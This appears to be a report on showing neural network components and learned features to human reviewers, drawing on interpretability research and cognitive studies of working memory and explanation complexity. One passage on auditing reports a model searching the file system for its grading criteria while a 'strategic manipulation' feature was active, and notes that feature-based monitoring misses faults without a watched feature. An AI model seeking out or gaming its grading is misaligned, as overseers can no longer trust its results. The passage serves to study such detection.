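# Presenting Thousands of Neural Network Components to Human Reviewers

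## What there is to show: neurons, channels, features and their numbers

A neural network is a program that computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does a fixed kind of arithmetic on it using weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights are learned in training rather than written by hand, so the code doesn't show what the numbers in the middle stand for. Interpretability research tries to find that out, and some of its tools display a network's internal parts, or components, to a reviewer, a person who inspects a model to find faults or confirm there are none. This is difficult because there are so many components. One layer of a fairly small image network produces about a hundred thousand numbers for a single photograph, and for language models researchers now learn dictionaries with tens of millions of entries.

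### One layer, one photograph

The standard example is GoogLeNet, an image classifier introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014). It takes a photograph and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes, such as "Labrador retriever". Like other convolutional networks, it runs the same set of detectors at every position of the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as a three-dimensional block of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the detector, or channel. Each cell of the block is a neuron, and the number in it is the neuron's activation, or how strongly that channel fires at that position.

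A hypothetical layer with 14 by 14 positions and 500 channels has 196 times 500, or 98,000, neurons. GoogLeNet has several middle layers of similar size, with 14 by 14 positions and 512, 528 or 832 channels. The 528-channel layer has 103,488 neurons. The network computes a new value for every neuron each time it processes a new photograph.

There are a few obvious ways to divide such a block. Taking all the channels at one position gives a list of 500 numbers that describes what the network detects there. Taking one channel across all positions gives a 14 by 14 map of where one detector fires. One can also take a single cell, which is the value of one channel at one position.

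### Pictures in place of index numbers

However the activations are divided, the reviewer is left with entries like "channel 237, row 5, column 9: 4.1", which mean nothing to anyone. Feature visualization adds an image of what the neuron responds to. (The name is older than the narrower sense of "feature" used below.) The usual method starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to its pixels that raise the chosen neuron's activation, until the image shows what excites that neuron strongly. One could instead search a collection of photographs for those that excite the neuron most, but the photographs found for a dog-snout detector would also show collars and lawns. Olah and colleagues chose the optimized images to avoid such accidental correlations.

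A semantic dictionary pairs each activation with the picture for its neuron and sorts the pairs from the strongest activation to the weakest. For a spot on a Labrador's head, the list of 500 numbers becomes a row of small pictures, starting with a floppy ear, a dog's snout and some fur.

Pictures can show what a detector responds to when a verbal label would be too coarse or hard to find. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ear is and in what surrounds it, and labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide those differences. Other detectors may respond to things that are easy to recognize but hard to name, like the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

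All of this assumes that a neuron means roughly the same thing from one image to the next, and that the picture shows that meaning. Olah and colleagues chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, but they acknowledged that they did not know why, and that they still found many neurons without a clean meaning.

### How much a component contributed

A semantic dictionary shows what the network detected. It leaves open whether the detection made any difference to the answer. Attribution estimates that difference, and the simplest version multiplies two numbers: the neuron's activation, and the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would rise if that activation rose. With invented values for the "Labrador retriever" score:

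- floppy-ear neuron: activation 4.0 × gradient 0.5 = attribution 2.0
- fur neuron: activation 6.0 × gradient 0.1 = attribution 0.6

The fur neuron fires more strongly, but the ear neuron contributes more than three times as much to the answer. A tool scores a channel by adding up the products over all 196 positions, and scores a position by adding them up over all the channels.

The product is a linear estimate, so it can be wrong where the network is nonlinear. Suppose the Labrador score rises with the ear neuron's activation up to 3.0 and then stays flat. At 4.0 the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though switching the neuron off would lower the score. Olah and colleagues knew that attribution methods had been questioned, partly because the result can depend on the path along which one imagines the activations changing. They considered attribution between neighboring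 layers sound because the mapping there is nearly linear. For layers further apart, they had only their experience that attribution from high-level components to the output was much more consistent than attribution back to the pixels.

### Too little or too much

Olah and colleagues identified flaws in their own displays. A display by position merges everything the network detects at that position. A list of channels can show that a floppy-ear detector helped with the classification, but it omits where in the image the detector fired, which is a large part of what makes the fact interesting. Sums can also hide a channel's effects. A channel that adds 2 to the score at one position and subtracts 2 at another has a total of zero, so any tool that ranks channels by their totals will put it at the bottom.

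Single neurons avoid the merging, but there are tens of thousands of them. Even the hundreds of channels, they wrote, "can be overwhelming to show users", and a person would need hours to go through the long tail of channels that each affect the output slightly. Neither is what they called "human-scale", meaning few enough components, with clear enough meanings, for a person to use in the time available. They also recognized that grouping components to get a smaller set always loses information. They proposed matrix factorization, a technique that computes a new, small set of groups for each image.

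Experienced interface designers judged that hundreds of channels overwhelm people. This is plausible, but the article reports no user tests and does not measure how much a person can take in.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so the neuron works less well as the smallest meaningful unit than the 2018 statement suggests. One detector in GoogLeNet responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A reviewer who sees such a neuron fire learns only that one of these things is present.

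A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A space of several hundred dimensions can hold only several hundred directions that are all at right angles to each other, but it can hold many more that are *nearly* at right angles. A network could therefore give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, with a little interference between them. The interference stays small as long as only a few of the concepts occur in any one input.

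Superposition may not fully explain why one neuron responds to several concepts, though. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Every input contains exactly one of four concepts, A to D, and the correct next word is different for each.

If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favors the neuron that mixes two concepts, even without superposition. They concluded that designing language models with clean neurons was probably a dead end, and turned to extracting cleaner units from existing models.

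### Features learned from a model's activations

The tool they used is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It approximates each list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of fixed directions:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction in the layer's activations, $f_i$ is how strongly that direction is present in this input (zero or more), and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training penalizes both the error of the copy and the total size of the $f_i$. The second penalty makes nearly all of the $f_i$ zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each of the few remaining directions stands for one concept. The directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the features, and the full set of them is the model's feature dictionary.

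A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs a computation rather than its own input (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). It reads the input to one of the language model's MLP blocks (the part of a layer that processes each token, a word or piece of a word, separately) and learns to produce the block's output. It therefore offers a readable substitute for one of the model's steps, while a sparse autoencoder describes a state of the model.

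The substitute matters for attribution. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The paper also held fixed the model's normalization factors and its attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear up to the second feature's activation threshold, so activation times gradient gives the exact effect in the simplified model instead of a rough estimate. The paper draws these effects as an attribution graph. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model moved information from one token to another.

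To a reviewer, a language model feature looks much like an entry in the 2018 dictionary, with text instead of a picture. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) show the passages that activate each feature most, with the responsible words highlighted. One feature activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Passages from a dataset reintroduce the accidental correlations that optimized images were meant to exclude, so the researchers also had a language model rate how well each of several descriptions fitted the text. They also changed the features' values to see whether the model's behavior changed to match.

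### How the count grew

Cleaner units are much more numerous than neurons. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features, or 256 for every neuron. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained dictionaries of up to 33,554,432 features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

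Two smaller open releases from 2026, *Qwen-Scope* (Deng et al.) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al.), cover Qwen, a family of openly available language models.

| Work | Model and coverage | Features | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1, 4 or 34 million | under 300 on average |
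| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, all layers together | 300,000 to 30 million | about 100 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, single-layer autoencoders | 16,000 to 1 million each | 10 to 150 |
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, each layer | 32,000 to 128,000 each | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, three sites in each layer | 16,000 or 65,000 each | 80 or 160 |

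The rows aren't directly comparable, because some dictionaries cover a whole model and others a single layer. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model has 80,000 features for each of its 64 layers, or about 5 million in total. This is well below the Anthropic figures, though developers of closed models need not publish the size of every dictionary they use.

Dictionary sizes also overstate how many features there are to review. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65 percent of the features were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens. That leaves roughly 12 million live features. The 4-million-feature dictionary had 35 percent dead and about 2.7 million live, so the largest dictionary was eight times the size but had only a little over four times as many live features. Larger dictionaries are still useful for capturing rare concepts. Templeton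 and colleagues found that the less often a concept appears, the larger the dictionary has to be before it contains a feature for that concept. However, for the outputs of attention layers, He and colleagues found that their 65,000-feature dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably than the 16,000-feature ones, perhaps because the larger dictionaries split stable features into less consistent fragments.

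Only a small fraction of a dictionary's features are active at once. In Claude 3 Sonnet, it is fewer than one in 100,000 on an average token. For a single token, this nearly solves the 2018 problem, since a person can look through a hundred features. But a hundred features per token over a conversation of 1,000 tokens makes 100,000 activations, about as many as there were neurons in the GoogLeNet layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) puts the figure for even short transcripts at thousands to millions, and adds that many of the features are "boring", concerned with syntax or with the particular words the model used.

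### What the reviewer is looking for

The number of components a reviewer must consider depends on the question. Often the reviewer wants to know why a model produced one particular output. Only components active on that prompt can matter, which rules out most of the dictionary. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the name of an invented organization, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The explanation runs from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each, and then to the output.

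A reviewer may also ask what a model can represent at all, and every feature in the dictionary is relevant to that question. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, flattery, security flaws in code and the production of biological weapons. They warned against reading much into this, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model would have trouble recognizing a fraudulent email, for example, without some representation of deception.

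The hardest case is a fault that the model's behavior does not plainly show. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes choosing features for a predefined list of concerns, such as deception and cheating on tasks, with some additions from earlier investigations. It sampled transcripts from training and flagged those on which such a feature reached the top 1 percent of its usual range. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work. Many other flags were false alarms because the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. An automated step removed those before people looked at the most worrying groups.

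The method found real episodes, but it could only find them through features that someone had thought to watch. Templeton and colleagues describe their own 34-million-feature set as incomplete, so a search like this could miss a fault that has no feature of its own.

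## How much an explanation can contain before people stop using it well

The 2018 call for "human-scale" explanations came without a number. Experiments can help to supply it if one separates three quantities that the phrase runs together:

- how many items are on the screen
- how many of them the reviewer must hold in mind at the same time to reach a conclusion
- how long it takes to read them

A list of 200 features puts little strain on memory, because a reviewer looking for signs of deception can judge each entry by itself and then forget it. An attribution graph with only six nodes can be harder. Suppose two features promote an answer, another suppresses it, and a fourth weakens the suppressing one. To work out the net effect, the reviewer has to keep all four in mind at once, along with which acts on which. Reading time depends mostly on how long each entry takes to read. If it takes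 half a minute to read the passages that activate a feature, 20 features take ten minutes, however simple the layout.

### What working memory can hold

Working memory is the small store of information that a person can keep active while thinking. The famous estimate of its size is seven items. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) discusses two limits of about that size. People can repeat back roughly seven digits, and they can sort simple stimuli, such as tones of different pitch, into roughly seven categories before they start to mix them up. Miller suspected that the match between the two limits was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

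Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, treated the figure of seven as a rough estimate and argued for a real limit of three to five items. Cowan's average of about four applies only when people can neither rehearse the items nor use what they already know to combine several into one. The number is still disputed, and Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare a four-unit model with a seven-unit one. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a review, puts the limit at four plus or minus one and says an unrehearsed item lasts 15 to 20 seconds.

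The items in these estimates are chunks, and a chunk can be large. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are only three chunks for someone who knows the agencies CIA, FBI and NSA, but nine for someone who has never heard of them. Chunks can also contain other chunks, as when letters make up words and words make up phrases, which *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) points out. So a reviewer might cope with a large network if its parts fall into familiar groups.

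People seem to lose track of how items belong together before they forget the items. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people memorize word lists of different lengths and tested them on a randomly selected word. They made more errors with longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another from the same list and very rarely chose a word that had not been on it. If the same holds for attribution graphs, a reviewer may remember that two features were active but forget which influenced the other, which is the information the graph adds to a plain list.

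In cognitive load theory, which comes from research on teaching, material is difficult when its elements make sense only in relation to one another, because the learner has to process them together. A short equation can therefore be harder than a long list of foreign words, since the learner can study each word separately but has to take in all the equation's terms at once. This difficulty is called intrinsic load. Poor presentation adds extraneous load, and the two together have to fit within working memory. Better layout therefore matters most when the material is highly connected. By this reasoning, tidying up an attribution graph should help a reviewer more than tidying up a list of unrelated features.

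These findings don't establish a limit of four or seven items for a display. People in the memory experiments could no longer see the items when they were tested, whereas a reviewer can look at a display again or take notes. Finding out how many items are too many for a display requires testing displays.

### A claimed limit of 32 concepts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested explanations of image classifiers that consist of named concepts with weights. An explanation of why a model labels photographs "golf course" might add 2.61 for grass and 1.85 for sky, subtract 1.94 for a building, and include other weighted concepts and a constant of 3.71. A photograph with grass and sky but none of the other listed concepts scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. Each scene label gets a score this way, and the label with the highest score is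 the explanation's prediction of the model's output. People choose these concepts in advance, whereas the features in a feature dictionary are learned, but a list of labeled features with attributions looks much the same to a reader.

Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted that people could reason with the 112, 660 or even 1,197 concepts that existing methods used. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each person one kind of explanation, either 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example photographs for each scene. People in the concept groups ticked every listed concept they could see in a new photograph, while the interface added up the scores for four candidate scenes. They then picked the scene they thought the model had predicted. The researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would give the model's prediction the highest score.

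| Explanation | People | Median time per image | Concepts recognized | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 s | no concepts | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognized" is the share of concepts that people ticked, out of the listed concepts that were present in the photograph. A random guess among four scenes would be right 25 percent of the time.

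With longer lists, people took more time overall and recognized a smaller share of what was there. They spent less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with lists of 8 and 1.4 seconds with lists of 32, so they may have been skimming. Part of the drop in recognition may also come from harder concepts. One list of 32 included "ashcan", "awning", "pedestal" and "trade name" as well as "wall" and "sky", and an awning is harder to notice than the sky.

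Accuracy at predicting the model's answer hardly changed. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated this accuracy from the concepts people ticked, counting the scene with the highest score as the prediction. It measures how well people's ticks worked as input to a sum the computer did for them, so nobody had to keep 32 weights in mind. The extra concepts also tended to matter less. On one screen with 32 concepts, "skyscraper" had a weight of −2.73 for one of the scenes and "mountain" had 0.07, so a person could miss the mountain without changing the result.

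Finally, the researchers asked people how many concepts they would like an explanation to have. A bar chart showed that explanations with more concepts matched the model's predictions more often, so people had to weigh simplicity against correctness. The shortest option, 4 concepts, got 12 percent of the votes, 8 got 28 percent, 16 got 33 percent, 32 got 21 percent and 64 got 6 percent. One participant explained the choice with "the lesser, the better", while others wanted the most correct explanation they could get.

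Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations with at most 32 concepts, so their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that explanations become much less useful in practice beyond that number. Performance didn't break down at or below 32 either. Recognition fell by 10.7 points between 8 and 16 concepts and by only 4.2 points between 16 and 32, so a limit based on recognition would be closer to 8. A limit based on accuracy, if there is one, would have to be above 32.

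The accuracy figures are also too noisy to settle that, with standard deviations of 22 to 27 points in groups of 25 and 50 people. If these describe differences between participants, the gap between the groups with 8 and 32 concepts has a margin of error of about 11 points, so a ten-point drop in accuracy could have gone undetected.

The remaining evidence is the votes, but people voted on 64 concepts after seeing a sample explanation and a chart, without having tried to use one. The study's design provides better evidence of strain. The group with 32 concepts saw only 5 photographs each, because with 10 the study had become "too long and overwhelming". At the median speed, ten photographs would have taken less than eight minutes. This suggests that reading time was a problem, at least for people paid by the task, but it does not show that 33 concepts are too many to understand.

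The number has since become a design rule. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, cite the experiment as showing that people can realistically reason with only a small number of concepts, typically 16 or 32, and they use 16 in their main experiments. Sixteen is a reasonable choice and slightly more popular than the others, but the experiment did not find that people fail to reason with more concepts.

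An explanation can also include only as many concepts as the model's prediction requires. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when all other concepts are erased from the model's internal representation. For some photographs of ships, "harbour" alone is enough. They report that a few short sets account for most of the images they studied. However, "minimal" means only that no concept can be dropped, so a set could contain 50 concepts if the model depended on all 50. The method therefore does not guarantee short explanations for other models or images.

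### New concepts take longer than extra lines

Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the number of items on the screen. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares several ways of making an explanation more complex. The explanations were short lists of if-then rules, such as a rule for what an alien wants to eat when it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. The rules were about aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Half of the experiments were about alien recipes and half about alien medicine.

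The team wrote the rules by hand and varied three things:

- length, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each line's output
- new concepts, with 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions that recur in the rules, either written out each time or defined once under a name
- repetition, with each condition appearing in 2, 3, 4 or 5 places

For each set of rules, people predicted the system's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation was right, and judged whether it would still be right if one fact about the alien changed.

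Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments. They dropped those who failed the practice questions and a few who took more than five minutes on a single question, which left 367.

New concepts slowed people the most, by about 20 seconds overall, compared with about 10 seconds for greater length. Repetition made a difference of a few seconds at most, which was not statistically significant. The fitted increase was about 6 seconds for each new concept and about 1 second for each extra line. This difference makes sense because people could scan the lines for the one that applied, but they had to combine all the new concepts to get the right answer.

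People took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when a recurring combination had its own definition and name than when the rules spelled it out each time, even though naming it made the rules shorter. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggested that the separate definitions made the explanation harder to scan, and that highlighting might help.

This is compatible with the benefit of chunks in memory research. CIA is a useful chunk because people already know it, whereas Lage's participants met their new concepts for the first time in the question and had to look them up. A tool that merges 20 features into one named group shortens the display, but it could cause the same trouble, because a reviewer who hasn't seen the group before has to learn it first.

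The ranking is less certain because an earlier report on the same kind of experiment, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), gives extra lines as the biggest cause of delay in one place and new concepts in another. In both reports, complexity slowed people down but had much less effect on whether they were right.

In the 2019 experiments, none of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which told people to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer on harder rules instead of making more mistakes. They had also excluded everyone who couldn't do the practice questions. A reviewer under a deadline might not take the extra 20 seconds, and might make a mistake as a result.

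People were less accurate when they had to judge whether a changed fact would change the outcome than when they predicted the recommendation, and in most of the experiments they took 14 to 21 seconds longer. Reviewers ask this kind of question all the time, because asking whether a feature mattered means asking what the model would have done without it.

### People who see a model's internals can miss its mistakes

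An explanation can also distract people from other things they should look at. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a fixed weighted sum of facts about each apartment.

In the main experiment, 1,250 people were split at random into five groups of about 250. Four groups saw the same apartments with the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its prediction alone or its weights as well. The fifth group had no model. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment.

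After ten practice apartments, people in the four model groups worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price estimate. The last two apartments were meant to mislead anyone who relied on the model. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high.

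People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not use the model better. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-input model without seeing its weights. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, since the model was more accurate than they were.

People who could see the model's weights corrected its prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and typical US prices, gave the same result. For someone inspecting a model for faults, correcting its errors matters more than being able to predict its output.

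Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload kept people from noticing that the apartment was odd, because they were busy with the weights. Alternatively, people who had just worked out the model's high prediction for themselves may have stuck close to it.

In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before being introduced to the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. A fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction, and the disadvantage came back. But when a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people who saw the weights did about as well as the others. This result fits the overload account, since the message pointed out what people had presumably overlooked.

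However, "overload" may be the wrong word. The fourth experiment used only the two-input model, so the display that made people do worse contained two weights, well below even Cowan's limit of four. The earlier experiments had shown no strong effect of the number of inputs on how well people caught mistakes. People seem to have done worse because of where they looked. If so, cutting a display from 50 features to 5 would not necessarily help a reviewer notice something strange in the transcript beside it.

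The number of inputs did matter on ordinary apartments. People who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than the other groups, including those who saw no weights. Their own estimates were also further from the model's and had larger errors. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared in the first two experiments. They suggested hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, warning users about unusual cases, and having people make their own judgment first. Their data give some support to the warning and the early judgment, but they did not test hiding the internals.

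### Experts with hours to spend

Nearly all the evidence above comes from lay people on Mechanical Turk who spent seconds or minutes on each question and had a reason to hurry. Lage and colleagues noted that their participants may have preferred simple explanations partly because finishing faster meant a higher rate of pay. A reviewer auditing a language model may have days and would be looking for a fault that matters. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the number of components shown to experts working under those conditions. The auditing studies described later in this report compare whole tools rather than different numbers of components.

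Ramaswamy and colleagues expected their results on recognizing concepts to hold for experts too, since anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bed. They thought experts' preferences might differ, because a developer debugging a model may accept a longer explanation if it is more correct. The expectation about recognition is reasonable for beds but doesn't carry over to learned features. A reviewer has to read and interpret examples to recognize what a feature stands for, and knowledge of the field should help.

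More time helps with long lists, up to a point. Ramaswamy's participants took 1.4 seconds per concept when given 32 concepts. At that pace, a reviewer would need a little over two minutes for the hundred features active on one token, and about 40 hours for the 100,000 activations in a conversation of 1,000 tokens. Those participants were ticking off everyday objects, so the pace is very optimistic for features. Extra time also does little to increase the number of items a person can relate to one another at once, except by letting them write things down.

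People can hold more in mind when they know the material. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* puts the capacity of visual short-term memory at three or four objects, but notes that how much people retain depends on their expertise and the complexity of the material. In cognitive load theory, knowledge lets people treat several connected elements as one. Explanations that help beginners can therefore hinder people who already know the material. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2016) argue in *The expertise reversal effect is a variant of the more general element interactivity effect* that this reversal is a case of the same rule about connected elements. A display that suits Mechanical Turk workers may therefore be a poor one for specialists.

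The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* defines expertise narrowly, as knowledge of the particular task rather than high professional standing. An interpretability researcher who has spent months with one feature dictionary may well read a dozen of its features as a single familiar pattern. The same researcher would have to learn many of those patterns again when given a new model with several million new features.

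## What completeness means, and why it conflicts with comprehensibility

A display short enough for a reviewer to use leaves out most of the model. Whether the display is incomplete depends on the definition of "complete", and researchers use at least four.

### Four meanings of the word

The simplest measure of completeness is the share of components shown. A tool that lists the top 20 channels of GoogLeNet's 528-channel layer shows just under 4 percent of them. This share is easy to compute but not very informative, because it doesn't reflect how much each channel affected the answer. The list of 20 omits nothing that mattered if the other 508 channels were inactive on a given photograph, whereas a list of 527 channels could leave out the one that determined the answer.

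In attribution, completeness is a matter of sums. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call attributions complete if they add up to the change in the network's output between a baseline and the actual input. The baseline stands for the absence of anything to detect, such as a black image. If $F$ is the network, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline and $a_i$ the attribution to the $i$-th part of the input, then

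$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Activation times gradient can fail this test. If the floppy-ear neuron raises the Labrador score by 0.5 per unit of activation until its effect levels off at 3.0, it adds 1.5 in total. At an activation of 4.0, the gradient is zero, so the neuron's attribution is also zero and the attributions leave out that 1.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The ear neuron's gradient is 0.5 for three quarters of the way from 0 to 4.0 and zero for the rest. The average is 0.375, and multiplying it by 4.0 gives 1.5, the right total. They designed the method for a network's inputs, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends it to neurons inside the network.

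A correct total doesn't guarantee that each component gets the right share. Attributions computed along a curved path from the baseline to the input also sum to the correct total, but they can divide the credit differently. Several sets of axioms single out the straight line, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

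People who study circuits mean something stricter. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that carries out one task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their components were attention heads, which move information between tokens. They tested the circuit by knocking heads out, which meant replacing a head's activation with its average over similar sentences with random names. They set three criteria:

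- **Faithfulness:** the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is knocked out. This is narrower than asking whether an explanation is true of the model.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model still perform alike after the same heads are knocked out of both.
- **Minimality:** every head in the circuit makes a difference under some knockout.

The completeness test is there because models can have spare parts. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one works. An explanation that contains only one of them is faithful, since that circuit does the whole task. But if a researcher knocks that circuit out, the explanation has nothing left, while the model carries on with the other one. Wang and colleagues measure this gap with an incompleteness score,

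$$|P(C \setminus K) - P(M \setminus K)|$$

where $M$ is the model, $C$ the circuit, $K$ the set of heads knocked out of both, and $P$ the average performance. A circuit is complete if the score stays small for every possible $K$.

In GPT-2 small, knocking out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output reduced performance by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. The final circuit of 26 heads reached 87 percent of the model's performance. Knocking out random sets of heads, or all the heads with one role, gave small incompleteness scores. But a search for the worst sets found scores of up to 3.09, which is very large relative to the intact model's performance of 3.56.

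A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's performance, while the full circuit came within 0.46. Yet the simpler circuit was easier to prove incomplete. A close match in performance is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is complete.

The broadest sense concerns the system as a whole. For Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behavior in more situations. Anyone with access to a network can give a perfectly complete explanation by listing all its parameters and operations. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and 10 billion operations per image, which nobody could use. Gilpin and colleagues also require the description to be accurate, so their "completeness" combines how much an explanation covers with whether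 it is true. (The completeness score of an attribution graph is a narrower measure again, and belongs with the methods for selecting components.)

### One explanation, four verdicts

An explanation can be complete in one of these senses and badly incomplete in another. A small function from Sundararajan and colleagues is a good test case. Suppose a network has two detectors, A and B, and outputs the smaller of their activations, so it needs both to be active. Both detectors have a baseline of zero. On one input, A's activation is 1 and B's is 3, so the output is 1.

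Integrated gradients gives A an attribution of 1 and B an attribution of 0. Both activations grow in proportion along the straight line from the baseline, so A is always the smaller one and only its growth raises the output. A table that lists A as 1 and B as 0 is complete by share, because it shows every component, and by sum, because its attributions add up to the output.

A reviewer who reads that table would probably conclude that B doesn't matter and keep only A. But setting B to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the circuit consisting of A alone isn't faithful in Wang and colleagues' sense, let alone complete. The table also doesn't hold for every input. If A were 3 and B were 1, B would get all the credit. The sentence "the output is the smaller of A and B" covers every case, so it is complete in Gilpin and colleagues' sense, although it contains no attributions.

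Another attribution method raises the detectors from the baseline one at a time and averages over both orders. It gives A and B one half each, which also adds up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. The equal split seems less misleading here for a reviewer who wants to know what the output depends on, since it at least shows that B was involved.

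### The argument for a trade-off

Gilpin and colleagues hold that it is difficult for an explanation to be both complete and interpretable, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes the same point about grouping components. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A model's output depends on many components.
2. A reviewer can use only a few.
3. Reducing many components to a few discards information.
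4. So any explanation that a reviewer can use is incomplete.

For example, completeness by sum can't detect the information lost when a channel's effects cancel, as described earlier. Contributions of +5 to the Labrador score at one position and −5 at another add up to zero, but so do +1 and −1, so a reviewer can't recover the parts from the total. A list of channel totals still adds up to exactly the right output, because +5 and −5 also cancel in the full account.

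Adding the absolute values instead gives 10, which would bring the channel to a reviewer's attention but wouldn't distinguish it from one that contributed +10 at a single position. Reporting the positive and negative parts separately, as +5 and −5, distinguishes the two but requires a second number.

In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tried to measure such a trade-off. They explained image classifiers with a fixed number of concepts for each model and varied whether the explanation recorded each concept as present or absent, as a probability, or as an unrestricted number. They assumed that people would find "present or absent" easiest to understand and unrestricted numbers hardest. They measured the average distance between the explanation's output scores and the model's. For a model that tells indoor from outdoor scenes, the distance was 0.93 with unrestricted numbers and 4.20 with "present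 or absent", which fits the trade-off.

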